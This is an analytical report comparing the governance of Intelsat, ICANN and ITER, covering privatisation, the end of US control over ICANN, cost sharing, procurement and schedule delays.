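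The 1962 Communications Satellite Act allowed the President to authorise other systems if the national interest required them, and President Reagan used this power in November 1984. The new companies could lease capacity for private networks but could not connect to the public telephone system. PanAmSat, one of the five applicants, found its first foreign partner in Peru. It then argued with Intelsat over whether PanAmSat had to supply data on its whole satellite or only on the 5 of its 24 transponders (the units that receive and relay signals) that would connect the United States and Peru. PanAmSat became Intelsat's first private American rival when its satellite reached orbit in June 1988 on the first Ariane 4 (Arianespace, 2005). Europe had developed the rocket partly because the United States protected Intelsat.

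According to GAO's *Telecommunications* (1996), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, Intelsat repeatedly found that more traffic on rival satellites would do it no significant harm, and the FCC relaxed its limits on that traffic each time. The FCC planned to remove the last limits by January 1997. But they had kept rival satellites out of the telephone market for most of the period, and Intelsat's main competition there came from fibre-optic cables, which avoid the delay of a satellite call. These cables reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996.

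Intelsat also had advantages, because many of its members were both investors and regulators, and some allowed ground stations only if they used Intelsat's satellites. Private companies complained about this, while members complained that they had to serve everyone at uniform prices and reach agreement among more than a hundred governments. The United States proposed a smaller Intelsat with a private affiliate, but the talks dragged on. In US government testimony from 1997, *International Satellite Communications and the International Satellite Organizations, INTELSAT and Inmarsat*, Gleason attributed some of the resistance to members that were content with the existing system.

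Congress then passed the ORBIT Act of March 2000, which directed the FCC to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became an independent private company. Intelsat transferred its satellites and business to such a company in July 2001, and the former investing members received its shares. Private equity firms bought the company in 2005, not in 2001 as Pelton states.

### What remains of the treaty

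ITSO, the small treaty body that survived privatisation, is meant to hold the company to its "Core Principles", which are global coverage, service to countries that depend on its satellites, and access without discrimination. ITSO has no satellites, and its main tools are the Public Services Agreement, a contract with the company, and a claim to the orbital positions that the members registered before privatisation.

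In 2006 Intelsat prepared to buy PanAmSat, which would add heavily to its debts. In its *Petition of the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (2006), ITSO warned the FCC that the risk of insolvency was real. It argued that the United States had a treaty duty to make Intelsat honour the Core Principles, and asked the FCC to write protections into the company's licences. The purchase went through that July, and Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in 2020. Intelsat (2020) valued the shares held by outside investors at about $1.6 billion in June 2019. A year later, Intelsat put the figure at about $50 million.

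SES, a rival based in Luxembourg, bought Intelsat on 17 July 2025, and the combined fleet has about 120 satellites. ITSO still has 149 member states. Much of its *Chairman Document Combining all ToRs* (2026), from a working group on ITSO's future, covers relations with the merged company. The director general wants a joint commitment with SES to the Core Principles. In ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025), he complains that Intelsat ignored the agreed funding formula and chose a much lower amount.

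Members amended the treaty to protect their orbital positions if the company gives them up, misuses them or goes bankrupt. The change came too late for some positions. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) lists two that were lost over the Pacific, and the government responsible for one had asked to cancel that position's registration four days before the amendment took effect.

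### Did Intelsat fail, or finish its work?

Members could withdraw from Intelsat on three months' notice, yet membership grew from 11 countries in 1964 to 109 in 1985 and more than 135 a decade later. Governments stayed in but abandoned the idea of a single system and built others alongside it. The countries with the most traffic had the strongest reason to do so because Intelsat's pricing rule made them subsidize other countries' low-traffic routes. Pelton blames the owners more than the pricing rule. He thinks Intelsat was innovative, but that the telephone monopolies that owned it invited competitors by keeping the savings for themselves.

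An early standard for judging Intelsat supports the argument that it had done its job. A position paper in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* proposed judging the organisation largely by whether it provided "a high-quality, low-cost service". Intelsat met that standard well, with falling charges and worldwide coverage, at least for the telephone administrations that bought the circuits. Forethought says Intelsat also achieved its political aims, since it kept a near-monopoly for over a decade while Intersputnik stayed tiny. When the Cold War ended, the United States had much less reason to support Intelsat.

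But this describes Washington's job more than Intelsat's. A State Department official told GAO in 1996 that virtually all the members wanted to keep some intergovernmental structure, mainly to guarantee the services Intelsat existed to provide, so they evidently thought that work was unfinished. Fibre-optic cables would have taken much of Intelsat's telephone traffic even if every member had stayed loyal, so a smaller Intelsat was probably unavoidable. But converting it into a private company was a political decision, made mainly under pressure from the United States.

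## How did ICANN leave US government control, and who controls it now?

Intelsat began as a treaty organisation, and the United States pushed it to become a private company. ICANN was a private corporation from the start, but it worked under a US government contract for its first eighteen years. American officials had planned to give up control by 30 September 2000 but did not do so until 30 September 2016.

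### What ICANN coordinates

When someone types example.org, their internet provider's computer queries a root server to find the directory for names ending in .org. That directory points to the computer responsible for example.org, which supplies the numerical address. Endings such as .org and .uk are called top-level domains. An organisation called a registry keeps the directory for each one, and companies called registrars sell names to the public.

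This chain starts with the root zone file, which lists about 1,400 top-level domains and the computers that hold their directories. ICANN maintains the list as one of the IANA (Internet Assigned Numbers Authority) functions. The other functions are assigning technical codes that software needs and giving out blocks of IP addresses, the numbers that identify connected devices. Five regional registries distribute these blocks to internet providers.

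Froomkin (2011), in *Almost Free*, thinks IP addresses matter more than domain names, since a computer can be online without a name but not without an address. He adds that the five regional registries are independent and could band together if ICANN abused its position. Other organisations also run most of the infrastructure for names. The root servers have twelve operators, and Verisign, the American company that runs .com, edits the root file and sends it to them.

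### A Californian non-profit with a federal contract

Until 1998, Jon Postel, a computer scientist, largely maintained the lists himself under US government research contracts. As businesses moved online, companies that hoped to sell names under new endings clashed with trademark owners, who feared more misuse of their brands. Both sides took the dispute to the White House. In June 1998 the Commerce Department called on the private sector to form a non-profit corporation to run the system. Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in these debates, told Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, that the Clinton administration wanted to keep the internet away from both national regulators and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency.

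Postel assembled ICANN's first board "somewhat secretly," according to Mueller. Critics asked who could hold the board accountable, and the Commerce Department told ICANN to create a membership that would help elect directors. ICANN delayed the elections and cut the number of elected seats. Critics won some of those seats in 2000, but the other directors shut them out of decisions and later abolished the elections. One of these critics, Karl Auerbach, had to sue ICANN to inspect its records, and won in 2002.

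Three agreements tied ICANN to the Commerce Department. One set out the tasks ICANN had to complete, one covered joint research, and the third was the contract to perform the IANA functions for $0 a year. If the department withdrew its recognition, ICANN had to hand over its contracts with registries and registrars so that the government could install a replacement. Verisign also had an agreement with the department, which barred it from changing the root file without a federal official's written approval. Any change therefore required ICANN to request it, the official to approve it and Verisign to make it. Froomkin found one case in which the government bypassed ICANN's normal procedure, when it gave .us to a new operator in 2001.

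ICANN's private status was also useful to the US government. Froomkin argued in 2000 that the Commerce Department used ICANN to impose rules it was unable or unwilling to make itself, including an arbitration system that favoured trademark holders.

### Leaving in stages

Other governments resented this arrangement more as the internet spread beyond the United States. At the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which ended in Tunis in 2005, many wanted to move control to an international body. The US government refused, and the governments at the summit agreed only to create an annual discussion meeting, the Internet Governance Forum.

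ICANN used the discontent to its advantage by giving more influence to its Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which any national government may join. After 2002, ICANN's board had to negotiate with the committee before going against its advice. Froomkin thinks this won ICANN allies in other governments, often in their trade ministries, and made those governments more likely to press the US to give up control of ICANN. ICANN also looked into becoming an international organisation with legal immunities, but no government would support that against American opposition.

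In September 2009 the US Department of Commerce and ICANN signed the *Affirmation of Commitments*. Froomkin considers it almost empty as a legal document, because neither side could enforce it and most of ICANN's promises were old. More importantly, the department let the earlier agreement lapse and so lost the right to reassign ICANN's contracts. ICANN stopped reporting to the department and accepted regular reviews by panels drawn largely from its own participants. In exchange, it promised to keep its headquarters in the United States. The US government kept the IANA contract and its power to approve changes to the root.

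Some Americans had opposed giving up US control of ICANN. Three months before the Affirmation, law professor Jeremy Rabkin compared ICANN with NATO on the industry site CircleID (2009). NATO's members had complained about American dominance but preferred it to a weaker American commitment. Rabkin suspected that many of ICANN's critics would privately prefer US control too once they looked at the alternatives.

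Mueller dates the decisive pressure to the end of 2012, when an ITU conference in Dubai met to revise the international telecommunications treaty. Other governments pointed out that the United States praised private governance of the internet while keeping a special power over it. In June 2013, Edward Snowden began disclosing American surveillance. Mueller says control of ICANN had nothing to do with the surveillance, but the disclosures made it much harder for Washington to present itself as a trustworthy guardian.

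On 14 March 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that held the contract, announced that it would hand over its role. NTIA (2014) asked ICANN to gather proposals from the "global multistakeholder community", meaning the companies, engineers, user groups and governments that take part in running the internet. It ruled out any plan that would replace it with governments or an intergovernmental body. CircleID (2014) reported that the head of the ITU welcomed the announcement, while Mueller warned that ICANN wanted autonomy and would need other forces to restrain it.

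Reform of ICANN therefore became a condition of the transfer. The negotiations took two years, and Congress barred the agency from spending money on the transfer in the meantime. Senator Ted Cruz said the plan would give Russia and China power over the internet. Four states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge in Texas ruled against them on 30 September 2016, and the contract expired that night.

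Becker (2019), in *When public principals give up control over private agents*, treats the decision as a puzzle because the United States gave up both a source of power and its means of holding ICANN to account. In *Governing the Internet* (2016), the American law professor Kal Raustiala saw it as a way to protect private-led governance from states that wanted to replace it. Froomkin had earlier thought that Washington could use its power over the root at most once before other countries stopped relying on it. If he was right, the United States gave up a power that had little practical use and caused it considerable diplomatic trouble.

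### The Empowered Community

In the transfer, the government's contract gave way to the Empowered Community, a non-profit association under Californian law that can enforce ICANN's bylaws in court. ICANN (2017) lists the association's five participants, three of which together fill six of the sixteen voting seats on ICANN's board.

| Participant | Whom it represents | Directors it chooses |
|---|---|---|
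| Address Supporting Organization | The five regional address registries | 2 |
| Country Code Names Supporting Organization | Operators of national domains such as .uk | 2 |
| Generic Names Supporting Organization | Other registries, registrars, businesses, trademark owners and non-commercial users | 2 |
| At-Large Advisory Committee | Individual internet users | 1 |
| Governmental Advisory Committee | National governments | None |

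A nominating committee chooses eight more directors, and the chief executive holds the last seat.

CCWG-Accountability, the working group that designed the reform, proposed seven community powers in its *Annex 04* (2016). The community can reject budgets, strategic plans and ordinary bylaw changes, and changes to the fundamental bylaws need its approval. It can also remove a single director or the whole board and start a binding independent review. The GAC now counts nine powers, including a right to inspect records.

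Using one of these powers takes some organisation. If the board approves a budget that a group of users dislikes, the process runs as follows:

1. Someone petitions one of the five participants, which has 21 days from the official notice to accept the petition.
2. That participant has 7 days to persuade a second one to support it.
3. ICANN holds a public forum within the next 21 days.
4. The participants have another 21 days to decide, and four of the five must vote to reject.

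If four participants reject ICANN's budget, ICANN works under a caretaker budget until the board produces a new one. Recalling the board also takes four participants. Rejecting an ordinary bylaw change or approving a fundamental one takes three, but two objections defeat either action.

These thresholds make it hard for any single interest to take over, but they also make it hard for the community to act. According to NRO's *ICANN Empowered Community*, the five regional address registries, which act as a single participant, support a decision only if all five agree, so any one of them can prevent that participant from voting. Rejecting a budget then requires the votes of all four other participants. Governments also work by consensus and seldom agree on matters like this, so in practice one reluctant participant may be enough to protect the board.

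No one has recalled the board so far, and most of the community's business has been routine. It began with the approval of a new board committee to handle complaints. Participants discussed the committee at their first forum in June 2017, according to Digital Watch's *Empowered community’s cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* (2017). In 2026 the Number Resource Organization, which represents the address registries, told its members that the board had approved new budgets and that they could petition against them.

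The reform also limited governments' power. The board needs a 60 per cent vote to reject advice that governments have given by full consensus, but this threshold does not apply if even one government formally objects to the advice. If the board follows full-consensus advice and the community challenges the decision, governments cannot vote on the challenge.

### Four disputes over capture

While the United States still held the contract, its informal pressure probably helped to delay .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography, for years, but the government did not use its formal veto. In 2005 ICANN's board agreed to negotiate with a company that wanted to run the domain. Conservative groups sent the Commerce Department thousands of protests, and a senior official there asked ICANN to delay, as did the chair of the governments' committee. The board rejected the domain in 2006 and again in 2007.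 In 2010 an independent panel found that ICANN had not applied its own policies neutrally, and the board approved .xxx the following year, against the wishes of several governments. American officials expressed disappointment but allowed the change to the root.

Brazil, Peru and other countries in the Amazon region opposed Amazon's application for the .amazon domain, saying that a retailer should not own the name of a place they shared. The United States at first prevented a consensus among governments, but it stood aside in July 2013, which let them advise against the application. ICANN rejected it in 2014. Amazon won an independent review in 2017, when the panel decided that ICANN's board had deferred to the governments without examining their reasons itself. Two years of talks with the eight Amazon countries produced no agreement, and ICANN went ahead with the application in 2019. The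 governments' opposition delayed the domain for years but did not stop Amazon from getting it.

The proposed sale of .org exposed a gap in the new system. The Internet Society, an American non-profit, controlled the registry for .org, which many charities use. In November 2019 it announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. A few months earlier, ICANN had lifted the limit on .org prices, although almost all of the thousands of public comments opposed the change. CircleID's *Responding to “The Case for Regulatory Capture of ICANN”* (2019) called the evidence behind an investigation of such contract changes "deeply disturbing".

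The Empowered Community, which was supposed to supervise ICANN, had no power to veto the sale. When the address registries used their inspection right to ask how ICANN would make its decision, ICANN refused, saying that the right covered only its finances and board minutes, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, could question ICANN more effectively than the community could, because his office supervises the state's charitable corporations. He demanded documents in January 2020, and in April he wrote to ICANN urging it to reject the sale. Two weeks later the board refused its consent, citing the $360 million of debt the registry would have taken on. Many charities and members of Congress had also objected, so it is difficult to know how much Becerra's letter contributed.

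The strongest evidence of capture concerns .com. Verisign's separate agreement with the Commerce Department survived the transfer and still limits what Verisign may charge. The department froze the price at $7.85 a year in 2012, then in 2018 allowed increases of up to 7 per cent in four of every six years. ICANN, which describes itself as a coordinator and not a price regulator, put the same terms into its own contract in 2020, and Verisign agreed to pay ICANN $20 million over five years for work on internet security. By September 2024 the price had risen to $10.26, and a new period of permitted increases began in October 2026.

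Verisign's contract with ICANN also renews automatically unless the company seriously breaks its terms, so no competitor can offer a lower price. Across more than 150 million .com names, the price increases are worth over $350 million a year to Verisign, at its customers' expense. The US government approved the increases and bears at least as much responsibility for them as ICANN.

### Where the money goes

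Registries and registrars keep most of what people pay for domain names. ICANN collects roughly 45 cents a year for each name outside the national domains, for an income of nearly $150 million. Verisign's revenue in 2024 was about $1.56 billion, two-thirds of it operating profit. Governments receive no dividend from ICANN, but the operators of national domains keep their own income and contribute to ICANN's costs only voluntarily, so staying in the system costs any country little.

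New domains also bring in money. In the previous application round, opened in 2012, ICANN auctioned names when rival applicants could not settle their claims. The auctions raised about $240 million, including $135 million for .web from a bidder financed by Verisign. ICANN kept this money apart from its ordinary budget and in 2024 used it to open a grants programme, with $10 million for the first cycle. Many other rivals avoided ICANN's auctions by holding private ones, in which the losers shared the winner's payment.

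ICANN has banned such private settlements, as CircleID's *After the Close* explains, so more of the money from contested names should go to ICANN. Its second large round of applications closed in August 2026. CircleID's *ICANN Reveals 1,615 Active Applications for 2026 New gTLD Round* counted 1,615 applications from 481 applicants, of which 1,610 applications remain. These would bring in about $365 million at the standard fee of $227,000, before discounts and refunds, and ICANN intends to spend the money on running the programme. According to CircleID's *From Apps to Agents*, investors with large portfolios of names are the leading applicants, .agent is the most contested ending, and some regions have few applicants. ICANN (2026) opened the applications to public comment on 17 November.

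### Is the industry in charge?

Some scholars are suspicious of ICANN because it depends on the industry's fees. Froomkin thought political capture unlikely but economic capture more plausible, because critics could point to an alliance of trademark owners and established registries that had kept newcomers out for years. His proposed remedy was competition law. *ICANN Inc* argues that none of the usual restraints on a corporation apply, since ICANN has no shareholders, competitors or regulator, and that it has offered opportunities to comment instead. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *ICANN Should Move Toward Greater Private Sector Accountability*, the economists Lenard and White also see too little accountability but would fix this by having registries and registrars govern ICANN. That might restrain ICANN's spending, but it would give formal control to the companies Froomkin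 worried about.

In *Who's behind the wheel?*, Antoine (2026) compared twelve internet bodies and found ICANN the most independent of corporate interests. Her measure combines staff size with the share of board members who work for companies or business associations. A large staff reduces reliance on outside expertise, but ICANN funds its staff with fees from the domain-name industry, and Antoine does not test whether its decisions favour that industry. She also leaves out the influence of states, so her result is compatible with the US government's role in setting .com prices.

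Mueller has a more favourable view. According to the Internet Governance Project's (2025) summary of his book on the transfer, he believes the 2016 reforms gave ICANN proper accountability structures and that its independence has kept the internet's registries out of power struggles between states. He concedes that open participation favours specialists and businesses that have the time to take part.

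### Why nobody has left the root

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested ICANN's neutrality. Digital Watch's *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space* records that Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke .ru, .рф and .su. He also asked it to help cancel the security certificates of Russian websites and to shut down the root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused within days, replying that ICANN existed to keep the internet working, that its policies gave it no authority to disconnect a country, and that acting on one government's request would destroy trust in the system. The regional registry for Europe also declined to withdraw Russian internet addresses.

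Russia had already prepared for disconnection with a law that took effect in November 2019. It provided for a national naming system, which Russian internet providers have had to use since 2021. China's registry experimented in the 2000s with names in Chinese characters that worked only for users whose providers supported them. ICANN responded by allowing national domains in non-Latin scripts, and in 2010 it added the Chinese-character ending for China to the root. Beijing engineers later joined Japanese and American colleagues in a test network with its own root servers, though the network kept ICANN's list of domains.

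Copying the root file is easy and does no harm as long as the copy stays the same. Problems begin when a country changes its copy. Suppose a country with 100 million of the world's six billion internet users adds its own version of .shop and gives the names to different owners. A business that registers a name in that version can reach fewer than 2 per cent of the world's users through it. A customer abroad who types the same address reaches someone else, and emails may go to the wrong company. The rest of the world is harmed much less, so few outsiders have a reason to switch to the new root. The country's own exporters and banks would probably keep using the original root or buy names under .com as well.

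The same dependence limits whoever controls the root. Froomkin imagines the United States deleting an enemy country's domain. Internet providers could restore the entry from a backup, and the enemy could give its military a list of numerical addresses in advance. Other governments would then move to a root that Washington could not alter. In 2016, a US appeals court refused to let victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran seize its domain, .ir, partly because a forced transfer could lead other operators to abandon ICANN's system. Proposals to govern AI through an internet-style network lack this protection, because a country with a copy of the model weights can use them without anyone else's cooperation.

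Governments that dislike ICANN have therefore tried to move its functions to the UN more often than they have tried to leave. At the Dubai conference, Russia, China and several Arab states circulated a proposal that would have given governments equal rights to manage names and addresses. They withdrew it after strong opposition, and 55 of the 144 countries with voting rights still did not sign the milder treaty that resulted. The UN's 20-year review of the Tunis summit, which ended in December 2025, made the Internet Governance Forum permanent but gave the ITU none of ICANN's functions. Mueller had predicted in May that the UN would have little influence unless the most powerful states decided to write a treaty, and he saw no sign that they could agree on one.

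## What do ITER's members get for their money, and why has it taken so long?

ITER's members have to build a reactor, whereas ICANN can run on modest fees because other organisations own the machines it coordinates. When ITER's members signed the founding treaty in 2006, they expected to switch the reactor on about ten years later. They now expect to start research in 2034 and to run the most important experiments from 2039.

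### What the reactor should prove

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse only when they collide at great speed, so a reactor has to heat the fuel to about 150 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and it would cool at once if it touched a wall. ITER is a tokamak, a type of machine invented by Soviet physicists that uses magnets to hold the plasma away from the walls of a ring-shaped chamber.

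Heaters have to replace the heat that still leaks out of the plasma. A bigger plasma stays hot more easily because it produces fusion heat throughout its volume but loses heat through its surface. In 1997 JET, a European tokamak in England with about a tenth of ITER's plasma volume, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. ITER should produce 500 megawatts from 50 megawatts of heating. Its chamber has an interior volume of 1,400 cubic metres, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and this size explains much of the cost.

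The tenfold gain counts only the heat that enters the plasma, and the magnets, pumps and refrigerators need far more power than that. The founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), obliges the host to provide up to 500 megawatts of electricity for short bursts and 120 megawatts continuously. ITER will generate no electricity. Its purpose under the treaty is to show that fusion power is scientifically and technically feasible, so whether a fusion plant can pay for itself will have to be tested on later machines.

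### How the members came together

The idea of a joint reactor reached the superpowers' leaders through Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev. *Science Mega-Project Communities* (Robinson, 2019), a thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved, describes how Velikhov suggested it to an American official, Michael Roberts, over lunch in Moscow in September 1985. Roberts could not take it to the president, so Velikhov went through his own government. Officials in Washington quarrelled over the proposal. Robert Gates, then deputy head of the CIA, wrote that a hurried evaluation had found "no good reason not to go forward". Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed cooperation on fusion at their Geneva summit that November. They had agreed on little else, and this kind of fusion had no military use.

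The United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan began designing the reactor in 1988. Ten years later they had plans for a 1,500-megawatt machine costing about $6 billion. The United States would not pay for it and left. The others cut the power to a third and the cost to roughly half, and finished the new design in 2001.

The United States rejoined the project to build this cheaper machine. In 2002 Robert Goldston, who ran Princeton's fusion laboratory, persuaded President Bush's science adviser that physicists could now predict how a plasma would behave, and Bush announced the return in January 2003. At the next negotiating meeting, in St Petersburg, the other delegations made Roberts wait outside for more than an hour to show their displeasure. Robinson mentions no other penalty. China joined at the same meeting, South Korea in June and India in 2005.

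### Cadarache or Rokkasho

Canada, Spain, France and Japan each offered a site. Spain withdrew its site in favor of Cadarache, in southern France, and in return Barcelona became the headquarters of Fusion for Energy, the agency that buys Europe's share of the parts. Canada found no backers and left the project in 2004. The choice was then between Cadarache and Rokkasho, on the coast of northern Japan. The United States and South Korea supported Japan, while China and Russia supported Europe, and neither side would concede.

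Goldston suggested that each side stop arguing that its site was better and say what it would give the other for yielding. The two sides then raised their offers until Japan accepted Cadarache in June 2005. In return, Japan received the right to name the first director-general, and Europe agreed to a ten-year research programme with Japan, the Broader Approach. Fusion for Energy's *Annual Report 2013* lists the programme's three projects: a large tokamak, a fusion research centre, and engineering work for a facility that would test materials. Europe also gave Japan some of its manufacturing work while still paying for it.

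Robinson's figures, from ITER's 2017 accounts, show the effect on manufacturing. The in-kind shares vary a little from year to year.

| Member | Agreed share of the cost | Share of in-kind work |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 45.6% | 32.7% |
| Japan | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| China | 9.1% | 11.2% |
| Russia | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| South Korea | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| United States | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| India | 9.1% | 5.4% |

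Japan did well out of losing the contest to host ITER, but the bargain hurt the project. The partners let Japan nominate the second director-general as well as the first, and politics also influenced appointments at lower levels. An ITER director told Robinson that a political appointment at the top was reasonable, but that most of the first department heads were also political appointees and had few of the skills they needed. Choosing an inland site also made transport harder than it would have been on the coast. The largest parts travel 104 kilometres by road at night, in about 250 convoys weighing up to 800 tonnes each.

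### What the treaty gives each member

Europe pays five times as much as any other member but has no more say over the biggest decisions. The ITER Council, on which every member sits, must agree unanimously to set the total budget, change the cost shares, appoint the director-general or admit a new member. India can therefore block a new total budget as easily as Europe can. On smaller matters, such as the annual budget, the members seek consensus and, if they can't reach it, hold a vote weighted by their contributions. Europe does have to agree to any decision on safety and licensing, because the reactor is on its territory.

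This makes it difficult for any one member to capture the project. No member has a position like that of COMSAT, which was Intelsat's largest owner and also ran its system. Europe's extra money mainly buys construction work, jobs and contracts near the site.

It doesn't buy extra knowledge either. By ITER's account, each member gets all the scientific results and all the intellectual property the project generates. This is accurate for research, but not always for commercial use. If a Korean company invents something while making a part, it may own the invention. The other members then get a free, permanent licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research, but they have to buy a licence to use it in a commercial power plant. The owner must offer them terms at least as good as it gives anyone else.

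A company keeps ownership of technology it developed before joining the project. If ITER needs that technology, the members can use it for free in public research, except for trade secrets. The central organisation may use those secrets to build and run the reactor, but other members would normally have to pay for them. National export controls override all these duties to share.

Finding out what there is to share has been the harder problem. Companies have to declare their inventions, but their contracts are with their own national agencies, and the central organisation cannot see the confidential terms. Robinson found that declarations had slowed and that members were growing discontented. One director warned him that, without sharing, the world could in theory pay for the same new technology seven times over.

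### Why members make the parts at home

ITER says about nine-tenths of its members' contributions are parts, buildings and services, while Robinson puts the figure at about 85 per cent. Each member has a national agency that uses public money to hire companies, mostly domestic ones, to make the parts the member has promised. More than a hundred agreements divide up the work.

Governments wanted to spend their contributions at home for two reasons. A member that had only sent cash to France would have gotten experimental results but no factories able to build the next reactor. Spending at home also makes the project easier for politicians to defend. Robinson calls the system inherently inefficient but thinks it has kept the project alive, because most of the money goes to the members' own industries.

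To make these contributions comparable, the members gave each part a fixed value in "ITER units of account". The supplier gets that credit whatever the part eventually costs, so each member bears the overruns on its own parts, and nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost. American officials estimated in 2014 that their 9.1 per cent share would cost between $3.9 billion and $6.5 billion. At that rate the whole project would cost $43 billion to $71 billion, if other members' costs and allowances for risk matched America's.

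ITER's central organisation designs and assembles the reactor, but the members' domestic agencies hold the contracts with the companies that make most of it. Didier Gambier, who then ran the European agency, told a meeting in 2008 that "the Domestic Agencies have the money, and money talks". If the central organisation's engineers need to move a cooling pipe by a few centimetres, they must ask the responsible agency, which negotiates a price with its contractor and pays from its national budget for a change that benefits everyone. If the pipe meets a part from a second country, that country's agency must do the same. An ordinary buyer could order both changes and pay for them itself.

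As a partial remedy, the treaty provided for the central organisation to have a team of its own staff in each member's territory. These teams could have checked quality in the factories. According to Robinson, the members never set up any of them because each preferred to manage its own work.

### One component, from order to repair

The vacuum vessel is the steel chamber around the plasma and the first barrier against a radioactive leak. It consists of nine sectors, each a slice of the ring weighing about 440 tonnes. Europe agreed to make seven and South Korea two. Europe fell behind, and in 2016 the members moved two of its sectors to Korea. India makes the shielding that fits between the vessel's double walls, and Russia and Korea make the ports, the openings through which heating and measuring equipment reach the plasma.

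Before a sector goes into the reactor, engineers at Cadarache attach a thermal shield made in Korea and two D-shaped magnets, forming a module of nearly 1,400 tonnes. Europe and Japan make the magnets from superconducting cable that six of the seven members supplied. A small error in one country's part can therefore delay the parts of several others.

Workers lowered the first module into the reactor pit in May 2022. Later that year ITER disclosed that the edges of the first Korean sectors did not match the specified shape, so welding machines could not reliably join one sector to the next. It also disclosed that chlorine residues from manufacturing had corroded and cracked the steel cooling pipes on the thermal shields. The French nuclear regulator had already withheld permission to begin welding the vessel. Workers removed the module in July 2023. Contractors built up the edges with weld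 metal, machined them to the right shape and replaced more than 20 kilometres of pipe. Workers installed the first repaired module in April 2025.

A single buyer might have run into the same faults, since nobody had made parts like these before, though resident inspectors might have caught them earlier. Dividing the work certainly made the faults more expensive, because by then parts from half the world were waiting on the repairs.

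Assembly has gone much better since. The sixth module was in place by July 2026, almost six months early. Europe completed its last vacuum vessel sector in October (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). The seventh of nine modules went in on 25 and 26 November, and the last two should follow by mid-2027 (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026).

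### Four schedules

A long-serving ITER scientist told Robinson that the project began "on the false pretence that everything was ready". The 2006 agreement relied on the 2001 design, but the people who arrived to build ITER soon found that much of that design was unfinished. They had to review the full design while the agencies were preparing to place orders. The schedule has moved three times since.

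| Plan | First operation | Deuterium-tritium fuel | Wait for deuterium-tritium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | | |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | 17 years |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | 19 years |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | 15 years |

Under the 2024 plan, the main experiment was thus only two years closer than it had been in 2010. The dates for first operation are harder to compare because the 2016 plan called for a brief, low-power test in 2025, followed by years of further assembly. Under the 2024 plan, the reactor starts later with more of its equipment in place.

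The Council's assessments of progress have not always been reliable. Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER remains on track* reported that in November 2011 the Council confirmed the project was on the 2010 schedule. By mid-2014 people involved widely accepted that 2023 was more realistic than 2019. The cost had roughly tripled from its 2006 level, to at least €16 billion.

The treaty requires an independent review of management every two years. William Madia, who had run two American national laboratories, led the 2013 review. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) quotes the review's warning that the project "is in a malaise and could drift out of control." Madia's team called the leadership weak, made eleven recommendations, and urged the Council to replace the director-general, Osamu Motojima, and cut senior management. An Indian team had raised many of the same problems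 in 2011. Robert Iotti, who chaired the Council in 2014, said that this time the Council took the criticism seriously. Motojima complained that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best people regardless of nationality. Iotti replied that Motojima had been able to, but had not always been willing to resist political pressure.

Outside pressure probably helped. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who controlled the relevant American budget, was threatening to cut all $150 million requested for the following year. GAO reported in 2014 that the expected cost of the American share had grown by almost $3 billion since 2006, and that American officials could not reliably estimate that cost while the international schedule was unreliable.

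In February 2014 the Council approved reforms in response to every recommendation. A year later it appointed Bernard Bigot, a French scientist, as director-general. He brought the heads of the national agencies into a joint project board and obtained a reserve fund to pay for design changes. The fund dealt directly with the problem of the moved pipe. Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union* records that the agency's director resigned in 2014 and that Pietro Barabaschi replaced him as acting director. Barabaschi has led ITER since 2022.

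Better management did not make the project affordable. According to Science's *Panel backs ITER fusion project's new schedule but balks at cost* (2016), expert reviewers thought a 2025 start feasible but did not expect the members to find the extra €4.6 billion it required. The Council told Bigot to fit the schedule to the members' budgets. The pandemic and the faulty parts then made that schedule impossible to meet, and the 2024 plan added about €5 billion to the cost.

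ITER (2025) reported that the project was slightly ahead of schedule in 2024 and 2025 and was spending less than planned. That is an improvement, but it is measured against a schedule the organisation had only just rewritten. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that the European Court of Auditors put the cost of Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than before. Press reports still give €19 billion for the entire project.

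The long delay has also created a problem with the treaty, which took effect in October 2007 and lasts 35 years. The last five years are for shutting the reactor down, so without an extension experiments would have to stop in 2037, two years before the reactor is due to first use tritium. The Council can extend the treaty by up to ten years, but only if it decides unanimously by October 2036. Even with the full extension, experiments would have to end by about 2047 unless France agrees to a shorter shutdown, while ITER plans twenty years of research, from 2034 to 2054. The members will therefore probably have to amend the treaty, and all of them would have to ratify the change.

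### Leaving, and refusing to pay

Members of Intelsat could leave on three months' notice, but ITER's members could not give notice until the treaty had been in force for ten years, and Europe, as host, can never leave. A member that gave notice in 2027 would leave at the end of 2028 and would still owe its full share of the construction cost. If it left once the reactor was running, it would also owe its share of the dismantling cost. A departing member would keep its licences to the project's technology. Leaving now would therefore save a member little except the running costs.

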